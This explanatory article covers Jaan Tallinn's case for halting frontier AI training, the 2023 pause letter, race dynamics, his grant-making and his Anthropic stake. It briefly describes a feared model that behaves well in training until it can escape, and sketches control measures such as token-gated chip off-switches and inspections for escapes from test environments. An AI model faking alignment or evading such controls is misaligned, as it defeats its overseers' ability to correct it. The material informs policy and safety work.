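# Jaan Tallinn and the funding of efforts to slow or pause frontier AI

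## What does Jaan Tallinn want slowed, and why?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor born in 1972, helped build Kazaa, a file-sharing service, and then Skype. He is one of the largest individual donors to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. In early December 2026 he told the BBC that the training of AI models should stop, though people could keep using existing ones. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI slips out of human control. He wants the halt because AI is now helping to build more AI, a process he said "needs to stop."

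Tallinn wants to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Proposals to restrain it range from mild to strong. A slowdown is any deliberate cut in speed short of a full stop. A pause is a temporary stop to training models above some level of capability or compute (the computing power used in training). A moratorium is a pause that governments impose. Since 2019, Tallinn has moved from the mild end of this range to the strong end.

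### Skype, Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute

Towards the end of his time at Skype, Tallinn came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that machines smarter than people could end human control of the future. Tallinn started out as a sceptic. The two men talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn went looking for holes in the argument and found none, he told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in April 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*

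Tallinn sent some money, but he thought it more useful to take the arguments to people who would listen to a founder of Skype. He later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Huw Price. In 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. He also bought stakes in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, to have a voice inside them.

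Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but is not its main funder. He and Matt Wage gave it seed money, according to an early description preserved in a start-up directory's entry on the *Future of Life Institute*. Elon Musk then paid for its first programme of research grants, and FLI has received more than 1,500 donations since, according to its *Finances* page. In 2021 a gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million at the time, greatly increased its resources. The gift came without conditions and became an endowment, which FLI used to cover its shortfall in 2025, when it did little fundraising. Tallinn's influence comes from his seat on the board, which he has held since the founding. He is the only donor who takes part in FLI's decisions, according to its *Frequently asked questions* page.

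### The argument for stopping

Tallinn told Labenz that humans, rather than chimpanzees, determine the future because humans are more capable, and that AI companies are working furiously to get rid of that advantage. He expects AI to be "very competent" and probably not conscious, and he thinks competence is enough to threaten human control. Anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the outcome, and AI is a way of delegating decisions to something that is not human.

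This matters more because, in Tallinn's view, the makers of such a machine have been losing the ability to choose its goals. In the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers wrote down the rules that human experts followed. Later systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of text, with little human say in what they pick up. In what Tallinn calls "summon and tame", a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, examines the resulting model, and then tries to correct it. The correction changes the model's behaviour, but many different motives can produce the same behaviour. He most fears a model that recognises it is in training and behaves as its trainers want until it can escape.

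The third step concerns AI research itself. In Palladium's July 2019 interview *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, Tallinn described the field as a joint effort of people and software. Google Brain had built AI that could create other AI, and he saw no guarantee that the next breakthrough would come from humans. By 2023 he thought the most obvious threshold to worry about was the point when language models can develop AI better than any human researcher. After that, he told Labenz, the most capable systems on the planet will appear "without any human help and possibly without any human consultation". The same fear is behind the moratorium he now wants. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) relays his warning from the BBC interview that models could start to improve their own capabilities with no human involved.

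The difference between AI helping with research and AI making human researchers unnecessary is one of degree. While people choose the experiments and read the results, they have a chance to notice a bad model and stop. Each task they hand over to AI speeds up the research and leaves fewer people in a position to notice a problem. So the argument has some force well before full automation. The forecast of extinction within a few years is a stronger claim, because it also requires the remaining steps to happen quickly.

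In 2023 Tallinn estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute carried a 1 to 50 per cent chance of a disaster that ends all life, and he thought such increases were coming every 6 to 18 months. His point estimate was the geometric mean, about 7 per cent. After five or six more steps, he said, "we are more likely dead than not". But at 7 per cent a step, the total risk is only about 35 per cent after six steps and doesn't pass one half until the tenth. A better-than-even chance of disaster after six steps needs about 11 per cent each, which is well inside his range. The range is too wide to show much about timing, but Tallinn's case does not depend on the exact number, because no regulator would accept even a 1 per cent risk per generation from any other industry.

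### Race dynamics

Tallinn says many of the people who run AI companies share some of this worry. He says they don't slow down by themselves because of race dynamics, the pressure on each developer or country to move faster than it thinks safe since rivals will not wait.

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or speed up. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

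| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A speeds up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers most prefer the top left corner, where both slow down. But if A expects B to speed up, A gets 0 from slowing down and 1 from speeding up, so A speeds up too. B reasons the same way, so they can end up in the bottom right corner, where both speed up and both are worse off. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks the chance that B will slow down is greater than one half.

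More rivals make this harder. Tallinn guessed in 2023 that about a dozen organisations could train a next-generation model within two years. If a developer needs all eleven of its rivals to hold back, and gives each an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is only about 31 per cent.

The problem gets harder if the table is changed so that speeding up while the other side waits is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner takes the market. Each developer then does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Trust and a way of checking on each other are enough in the first version, but in the second someone has to punish a developer that speeds up. Much of the disagreement over voluntary pauses is about which version is closer to the truth.

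Tallinn has pointed to evidence for both tables. He told Labenz that people in the leading labs, and even in rival labs, were discussing the need to coordinate, which fits the first table. Labenz then raised press reports of a leaked Anthropic fundraising document, which reportedly set out plans to raise about $5 billion and warned that companies that fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. That sounds like the second table. Tallinn, as an investor, would not comment on whether the document was accurate, but said that if it was, it was strong evidence of a race between American companies "that is going to get us killed".

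Tallinn does not think a company can solve this problem by being careful. Anthropic's reasoning, as he described it, is that safety research works best on the strongest models, so a safety-minded company has to train them. He called this a genuine dilemma, since every such training run also carries the risk that worries him. In his experience with both companies, Anthropic had a much stronger safety culture than DeepMind, but he still considered such differences secondary to the size of the risk. The same month, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", referring to his hope of steering AI by funding people who cared about its dangers. He now wanted governments to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a new model.

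### From preparation to a pause

Four years earlier, in the Palladium interview, he had asked for much less. He was unsure whether regulating compute was a good idea, and said, "I'm not saying that we should regulate it right now." He was sure only that governments should prepare to be able to do it. Compute appealed to him because it is hard to hide. Nobody can easily tell what a set of processors is running, but their number and energy use are visible, even from satellites. If things started to get out of hand, governments could control compute as they control nuclear materials.

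Tallinn saw little urgency because his median date for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across the board, was in the 2040s, although he put the chance of it arriving within ten years above 1 per cent. He said that if only ten years remained, trying to get governments up to speed would be "pretty much hopeless".

By April 2021, in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, coordination had become Tallinn's main concern. He said that people join races because others have, and then cannot get out. He thought humanity had sometimes done better, and cited the repair of the ozone layer under the United Nations. He was also troubled that people who trained large models were telling him they saw no diminishing returns. If more compute kept producing more capability, the time humanity had left was better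 counted in processor cycles than in years, and every new data centre would shorten it.

### The 2023 letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Tallinn told Labenz that FLI held a catch-up call on 21 March. Well-known writers had begun to voice alarm in public, as had people inside the labs in private. FLI thought an open letter could create common knowledge, because each worried person would learn that others shared the worry and also knew it was shared. In terms of the first table, the letter was an attempt to raise each side's estimate of how likely the other is to slow down.

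The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols under outside audit, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. The letter also asked for longer-term measures, such as dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of compute and liability for harm.

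GPT-4 was the threshold because it was the strongest model the public had seen. The letter gave no test or amount of compute for deciding whether a new system was "more powerful", so a lab that wanted to comply would have had to judge for itself. In practice, the request applied to very few organisations. Tallinn counted three in the first tier: OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind.

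Some drafts of the letter specified the length of the pause and others did not. Tallinn said the deciding argument for six months was that it would give "confidence that we can pause". He also considered what would happen if labs refused. People could say that a short pause would have succeeded if labs had refused an indefinite one, but not if they had refused six months. He also backed the letter as a way of asking "how about now?", because lab leaders often said in public that caution would be necessary at some point but never said when.

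Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Tallinn also signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the list of 29 March that SchoolsCompared reproduced. The count on FLI's site later reached 31,810, compared with about a thousand for each of FLI's earlier letters.

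Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of one of the papers the letter cites, objected that the letter took speculative ideas for granted and passed over the harm AI was already doing. Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that the letter did not ask for enough. Semafor's reporter doubted that any regulation could work, since building dangerous AI might soon take only a laptop. Tallinn's partial answer was that training the strongest models still needed huge data centres, which governments can see, though he accepted that this barrier would fall over time.

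The most common objection to a pause was competition from China. Tallinn replied in 2023 that China did not seem to be racing as intensely as the American labs, if at all, and that its government was unlikely to let a company release something uncontrollable on its territory. He expected that answer to hold for about two years, after which international agreements would matter more and more. That time has passed, so anyone defending a pause today needs a better answer than he needed then.

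When Labenz pressed him on what a six-month pause could achieve, Tallinn said researchers would learn more about how existing models work inside and society would get used to living with them. Neither is a condition for ending the pause. The closest he came to giving one was saying he wanted to replace blind training runs with runs that developers test at every stage, to give some guarantee about what is emerging, though he did not ask for zero risk.

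The three labs did not sign. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. According to Tallinn, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the discussion but thought government action would be needed. Three weeks after the letter, Tallinn still gave it a double-digit chance of bringing about a real pause, but it did not lead to one. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) later reported that Silicon Valley had ignored the call.

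By Tallinn's own reasoning, this failure was informative because the labs had turned down even a short stop. It is weaker evidence about a pause that governments enforce. The letter showed each lab that many people were worried, but gave it no way to check whether its rivals had stopped. In the two-developer example, each developer's decision depends on whether it believes the other has stopped.

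### From a pause to a halt

The Future of Life Institute's next large appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it, whereas the earlier letter asked for a six-month pause. The statement is also narrower than the letter, because it would ban a kind of system that does not yet exist and does not specify which of today's training runs lead towards it. It has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures, according to the institute's site.

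It is unconfirmed whether Tallinn signed the statement. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), named dozens of supporters but not Tallinn. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described him as a co-founder of FLI and an early investor in DeepMind, without calling him a signatory. He sits on the board of the organisation that published the statement, which is some evidence that he supports it.

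In May 2026, Tallinn talked with the physicist Steve Hsu in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. The conversation covers scenarios of self-sustaining AI before turning to the global race, which takes up the longest chapter, at about 33 minutes. These are the two parts of his argument, and he made both again in the BBC interview that December.

In 2019 Tallinn wanted governments to prepare, but now he wants training to stop. His time horizon has shortened from the 2040s to "the next few years". In 2023 he and FLI appealed first to the labs, with governments as a fallback, whereas now he looks to governments directly. He told the BBC that governments are more aware of the risks but have done little in practice, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). He now has a few years to persuade them, a position he once called hopeless.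 A remark in Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* suggests that he copes by concentrating on the cases in which his actions could still matter, which he finds healthier.

Tallinn still wants to stop the development of more powerful models and leave existing ones in use, as in the 2023 letter, and his reason is still that AI helps to build AI. He recently told the BBC that the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction when it blocked the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. That example fits oddly with his reason, because the developer keeps the model and can still use it to help build the next one.

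A halt would also need a definition of training. In 2023 Tallinn could point to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as the expensive and visible step that governments should control. Companies now get much of a model's skill from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards success at tasks such as coding. Days before the BBC interview appeared, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan argued against limits based on pretraining alone. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a raw model predicts text, misses what the later stage adds, and a lab can make the figure look worse without weakening the model. By OpenAI's numbers, as Dina reported, o3 scored about 0.902 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, where lower is better, so a limit on loss would apply to GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan worried more that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning,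 which he thinks may be riskier. Tallinn's call for a halt to all further training avoids that problem, but it goes much further than the letter that the labs ignored.

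## What has his money bought towards a slowdown?

Tallinn's donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, and he spent another $2 million on administration and on software for choosing grants. Tallinn (2025) compared this with the $42 million he had promised for the year, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100). 2024 was the final year of the commitment he made for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020). When a reader asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, given how soon he expects powerful AI, he said he had no plan. He explained that his timelines were uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

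His yearly overviews run from 2020 to 2024, so the best guide to his later giving is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant evaluations for him and a few other donors. He pledged at least $10 million to its 2025 round and ended up backing recommendations worth $34.33 million. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

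That jump came from a second donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The individual 2026 grants add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz, so Tallinn's own contribution hardly changed from the year before. About $9.0 million of his share is in matching pledges, which he pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere.

Tallinn said in 2025 that about half of his philanthropy was missing from SFF's list. The list shows about $39 million from him for 2024, which suggests that closer to a quarter was missing that year. The grants below are therefore only the visible part of his giving.

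### Six ways to restrain AI

Tallinn also publishes a list of what the show notes to Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* describe as his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It includes six restrictive measures: data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and a global off-switch.

Certification restricts large-scale computing to approved sites. A speed limit caps how fast chips may train or run a model. Liability laws let developers go ahead but make them pay for harm, so they slow only those who expect to cause harm and to lose in court. Labelling lets the public know when AI is involved but hardly affects training. A veto committee could refuse permission for a particular training run, and an off-switch would let someone stop AI computation everywhere at once.

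Certification, vetoes and an off-switch would give governments the means to carry out a pause, though none of the six is itself a pause. Tallinn described one way to build the switch in an earlier Manifold interview. He borrowed the idea from synthetic biology, where scientists make an organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. Each AI chip would contain a secure area that needs a steady supply of digitally signed tokens. If the supply stopped, the secure area would turn off the rest of the chip. A regulator could then halt a training run by withholding tokens, without sending anyone to the data centre. In a related design, each token would license a fixed amount of computing, so the same hardware would limit the speed of computation.

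In an online exchange in 2025, a critic told Tallinn that these measures were too soft and would put little or no pressure on AI companies. The critic had liked the liability proposal, but thought lobbying had since made such laws much harder to pass. The critic also thought labelling would be easy to achieve but restrain little, and that veto committees would give a false sense of security, because supposedly independent boards and trusts at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly failed to carry out their mandates. Certification, speed limits and the off-switch seemed to the critic technically appealing but complicated and mostly untried, and companies could cooperate at first and undermine them later. The critic wanted Tallinn to fund local coalitions against new data centres. These coalitions already have the support of residents and environmental groups.

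Tallinn replied that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update. He passed the criticism on to the people drafting one, but did not say that he agreed with it. "Too soft" describes labelling well, but a working off-switch would be extremely drastic. The critic makes a better point about enforcement, since four of the six measures need new hardware or a new institution before they can restrain anyone, whereas a campaign against a data centre can start with existing planning laws.

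### How the S-process sets a grant

Several evaluators direct SFF's funds through a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", so Tallinn's priorities do not determine who gets his money. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators, including the podcast host Nathan Labenz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

An applicant first asks for a speculation grant, an early payment that also guarantees a place in the round. People chosen by Tallinn or by an SFF adviser approve these requests. Each evaluator then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much value they see in each additional dollar of funding. The curve depends mainly on the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue, and revise their numbers. Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each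 evaluator to show how much he values letting that person direct his money.

Software then hands out the budget in small steps, for instance $1,000 at a time. At each step, the money goes to the evaluator the funder values most at that point, and that evaluator passes it to the applicant they value most.

Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, are helping a funder divide $300,000 between a campaign for a pause and a laboratory that designs secure chips. The funder gives out the money in steps, which are $100,000 each here to keep the example short. The numbers are invented. Both evaluators take into account what each applicant has already received.

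| Value placed on | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, by the funder | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben, by the funder | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Campaign, by Ann | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Chip laboratory, by Ann | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Campaign, by Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip laboratory, by Ben | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The funder values giving the first $100,000 to Ann at 10 and to Ben at 9, so Ann gets it and gives it to the campaign. The funder values giving Ann another $100,000 at only 8, so the second $100,000 goes to Ben, who gives it to the laboratory. Giving Ben another $100,000 is worth only 6 to the funder, so the third goes to Ann. She values a second payment to the campaign at 4 and a second payment to the laboratory at 3, so she gives it to the campaign, which ends up with $200,000 to the laboratory's $100,000.

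The campaign got most of the money even though Ben thought it worthless, because the S-process is not a vote and one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough. If the funder trusted Ben more and valued his three steps at 12, 9 and 6, Ben would direct two of the three steps. The split would then reverse, with $200,000 going to the laboratory and $100,000 to the campaign. The funder would have moved $100,000 away from the campaign without expressing any opinion about it.

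Something similar happened with MIRI, whose founder, Yudkowsky, thought the 2023 letter asked for too little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by evaluator group. Of the $1,607,000 for MIRI, $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three people who look especially for work against concentrations of power, and $46,000 came from the six evaluators of the Main Track. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in total, but the panel recommended almost $14 million.

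Tallinn still has a good deal of influence because he gives the evaluators guidance, decides how much to trust each one, and can adjust the final amounts. But evaluators may support work outside his priorities, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says they sometimes do. A grant to a pause campaign therefore shows that at least one evaluator valued it and that Tallinn let the result stand, but it is weaker evidence that he chose the campaign himself. Since 2024, SFF's Initiative Committee has also made grants without waiting for applications.

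### Campaigners, forecasters and lobbyists

Tallinn's clearest funding for a slowdown is recent. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for an international pause, and $38,000 from Tallinn for its German branch. PauseAI does not appear in the fund's lists for any earlier year. Of the grants in the 2026 round that Tallinn pays without a matching condition, only three were larger than the one to PauseAI Global.

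One of those three went to the AI Futures Project, which received $1,305,000. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress with two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. Tallinn has funded it in three consecutive rounds, including $505,000 in 2024 and up to $2,035,000 in 2025, of which $500,000 was a matching pledge. A commenter on his 2024 overview wrote that the project and its scenario got started in significant part thanks to him. *AI 2027* is therefore one of the few finished products that people have credited to this money, although a forecast can help a slowdown only by changing people's minds.

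It is not clear that his money paid for the 2023 letter. FLI received about $640,000 through SFF in 2019 and 2020, mostly from Tallinn or from an SFF account he had helped fund, and nothing through SFF after that. By late 2023, FLI was itself a donor in SFF's rounds. The largest grant in SFF's 2023 rounds was $3,247,000 for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities.

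Two smaller grants, $170,000 for "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs" in 2022 and $135,000 for "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" in 2024, seem from their titles to have supported the more radical argument that highly capable AI cannot be made safe at all. If that were true, pausing to do more safety research would be pointless, and only a permanent stop would help.

Tallinn's funding for American advocacy groups fell as his funding for PauseAI grew. In 2025 he backed four groups that work on AI legislation and public opinion: the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000), Encode ($516,000) and the Secure AI Project ($383,000). They received $3.3 million in total, but none of them appears in SFF's 2026 main round. SFF gives no reason, and they may have found other donors or not applied. The new money for PauseAI is less than half of what these groups received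 through SFF a year earlier, so 2026 does not look like a general surge in spending on political pressure.

Some of the money has funded work that addresses the objection that China would not stop. In 2024 Tallinn gave $500,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, and $580,000 to the Safe AI Forum, which organises them. In 2025 he gave the Oxford China Policy Lab up to $719,000. He also gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls chip exports.

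### Chips and inspections

Tallinn put more money into hardware before he put any into PauseAI. In the Manifold interview, he said he preferred built-in constraints to ordinary safety research because nearly every advance in understanding a model soon helps someone make models cheaper or more capable. A chip that enforces a limit has less of that problem.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a special round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which are devices attached to AI chips that can enforce rules on what the chips do. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the round's total at $4.1 million, of which Tallinn paid $2.7 million, FLI $1.0 million and the investor Blake Borgeson the rest. Tallinn's money went to the engineering firm Amodo Design ($1,094,000), two projects at Earendil ($1,229,000 together) and TamperSec ($376,000), which works on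 making hardware hard to tamper with. An off-switch depends on tamper resistance, since a token system is useless if the chips' owner can remove the part that checks the tokens. Outside the round, the Initiative Committee added $900,000 for flexHEG prototypes.

That makes $3.6 million from Tallinn in 2024, or about 7 per cent of his grants that year. The 2026 amounts are much smaller. TamperSec received $274,000 from him and $324,000 from Moskovitz for hardware security that supports verification and protects model weights, a model's learned numbers. Ulyssean, which builds tools for verification and security, received $92,000 from Tallinn and $246,000 from Moskovitz, after $186,000 from Tallinn in 2025. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping to an agreed limit. It bears on the next-largest question about a pause, which is whether anyone can make it work.

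A prize for inspections may cost him more than all the 2026 verification grants combined. SFF's sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, is offering $5 million to $20 million to whoever initiates "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier AI labs. Experts from one lab would help inspect another, with an independent party in charge. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from the lab or a model getting out of its closed test environment.

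Tallinn has promised the prize at least $5 million, plus up to another $5 million at a matching rate of 1:2 with other funders. If that means he gives one dollar for every two from others, his second $5 million would be matched by $10 million from them, and the prize would reach its $20 million ceiling, with half of it from him.

The inspections would not slow anyone by themselves, since a lab could pass and carry on at full speed. But they would get rivals used to letting each other in, which is a step towards the trust that the two-developer example lacks. Tallinn has not yet paid out the prize, and will do so only if somebody gets the labs to agree.

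### How much of the money goes to a slowdown?

A narrow count includes only the groups with "pause" in their names, PauseAI Global and PauseAI Deutschland. They received $1,535,000, or 2.4 per cent of the $63.64 million main round. Their share of Tallinn's own $34.1 million was 3.1 per cent.

A wider count adds groups whose work could help to bring about or enforce a slowdown, even if they do not campaign for one. The version below adds TamperSec and Ulyssean for verification. For policy and law it adds eleven groups:

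- AI Futures Project
- Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- Centre for the Governance of AI
- Foundation for American Innovation
- Good Ancestors Policy
- Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- Legal Safety Lab
- Oxford China Policy Lab
- Simon Institute for Longterm Governance
- The Future Society

Amounts are in thousands of dollars and include matching pledges.

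| 2026 main round | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Total | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups named for a pause | 1,055 | 480 | 1,535 | 2.4% |
| Verification | 366 | 570 | 936 | 1.5% |
| Policy and law | 5,543 | 3,850 | 9,393 | 14.8% |
| All three | 6,964 | 4,900 | 11,864 | 18.6% |

By this count, about a fifth of Tallinn's money in the round went to work that bears on a slowdown. Most of that fifth went to policy work, which has the weakest connection to a slowdown. Almost every grant is for general support, so a think tank can use it to work on rules that would not slow AI.

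The count could also be too low, because it leaves out METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in them. Both could supply the evidence that leads a government to act, and including them raises the share to 25 per cent. Two other grants are hard to place because SFF describes them only as general support. One is Tallinn's largest of the round, $2.7 million to Oath Technologies. The other went to Trustless TEE, whose name refers to a secure area inside a chip. If both belong under verification, they add another 6.5 percentage points.

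The narrow figure is small for someone who wants all training to stop, partly because of the S-process. Evaluators judge what the next dollar would do, and a young campaign group can run out of good uses for money long before a research institute does. The inspection prize also falls outside the round. If Tallinn pays out his minimum of $5 million and inspections count as work towards a slowdown, his share on the wider count rises from 20 to 31 per cent.

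## Do his investments in AI companies work against the aim?

Tallinn funds campaigns and hardware meant to hold back frontier AI, but he also owns part of Anthropic, one of the companies building it. He argues that Anthropic could have found money elsewhere and that his profits pay for AI safety. He is probably right about the first point, but there is little evidence yet for the second, because Anthropic's shares only began trading in November 2026.

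### DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, and sat on its board. Google bought the company in 2014. Yudkowsky had persuaded Tallinn that AI was dangerous before DeepMind existed, although Fortune (2020) wrote that his investment in the company first sparked his fear of AI. By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor.

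He also offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, where he regularly met Dario Amodei, but gave no money. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately. Tallinn led the first funding round for that company, Anthropic, in 2021. The round raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested.

Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, as someone who would represent his worries. In their 2026 interview, Hsu said he believed Tallinn had a permanent observer seat, which would let him attend board meetings without a vote. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected this. Hsu also mentioned a stake of about $10 billion, but the figure was a guess generated by an AI model, and Hsu warned that it could be totally wrong.

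Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It initially raised $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion after the underwriters bought extra shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). A day later the company was worth about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. Dina reported that it is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, a 0.1 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $1.1 billion, more than 20 times the total of Tallinn's grants in 2024.

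### Invest in AI and give away the proceeds

In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The idea was that an investor who fears AI would take a place that an indifferent one would otherwise fill, and the founders might listen to his concerns.

Two years later, in the 2025 exchange with a critic who called his priorities too soft, he relied on a different argument. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said that Moskovitz and FLI had similar policies and that he was open to a better one, but that it would have to account for how easily well-known AI founders raise funds. He thought that if he had stayed out, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies that came out of OpenAI. He added that he gives more when he is richer, and that his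 giving is more needed if AI progresses faster.

Those last two points make AI shares a hedge. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a donor has $100 million and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Each dollar given to safety does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 unit if it is slow.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of ordinary shares ($ million) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
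| Value of AI shares ($ million) | 160 | 20 | 90 |
| Good done by giving away ordinary shares (million units) | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Good done by giving away AI shares (million units) | 480 | 20 | 250 |

The AI shares earn less on average, but they do a quarter more good because they pay out when the money is most useful.

This works only if the donor can sell in time. When a commenter asked Tallinn whether he had managed to take any profit out of Anthropic, he didn't answer directly, but said that illiquidity, the difficulty of turning shares into cash, was a big constraint on his giving. He conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. If the donor in the table can't sell in time, AI shares do no good in the fast case, and their average drops from 250 to 10. The listing makes selling much easier, but early shareholders in a newly listed company usually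 have to wait some months, which matters to someone who expects extinction within a few years.

The hedging argument also requires that the investment not speed AI up by much. In the example, the hedge gains 50 million units of good. If fast progress does 10 billion units more harm than slow progress, the gain disappears once the investment raises the chance of fast progress by half a percentage point. A donor who buys Google shares on the stock market is unlikely to speed AI up, because the money goes to another shareholder, whereas Tallinn's money went to a new developer. So the hedging argument explains why a worried donor might own AI shares, but it does not justify helping to start an AI company. Tallinn's justification for that depends on his claim that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway.

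### Approval, competition and silence

Another participant in the 2025 exchange had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn agreed that the signal was a real drawback. This concern had given him pause at the time, and he had discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Soares. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that investors known to care about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Still, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allowed that the difference might not have shown yet.

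His point about venture capital does not resolve the worry about recruitment. A researcher who feared AI might have hesitated to join a new lab, then been reassured to see Tallinn among its investors. An ordinary venture fund could have invested the same amount, but it could not have given that researcher the same reassurance.

Tallinn raised the objection about competition himself. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was great, but also that "this is proliferation". He later gave Hsu an example of the damage more rivals can do, saying that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had planned for a while to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan failed after OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the companies and keep them close together. He had backed both DeepMind and one of the rivals he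 blames for the plan's failure. In his defence, OpenAI existed before the rival he backed, and even one close rival makes it hard for a company to stop and use its lead to work on safety.

The critic thought that Tallinn and Moskovitz should have worked with others to stop another such company from starting. If the wider AI safety community had also declined to help, Anthropic might have lost much of its early support. The critic accepted that this would have alienated the founders and that the community would have lost its influence and any profits. Tallinn replied that the founders would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought they simply did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The critic conceded that they could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture investors.

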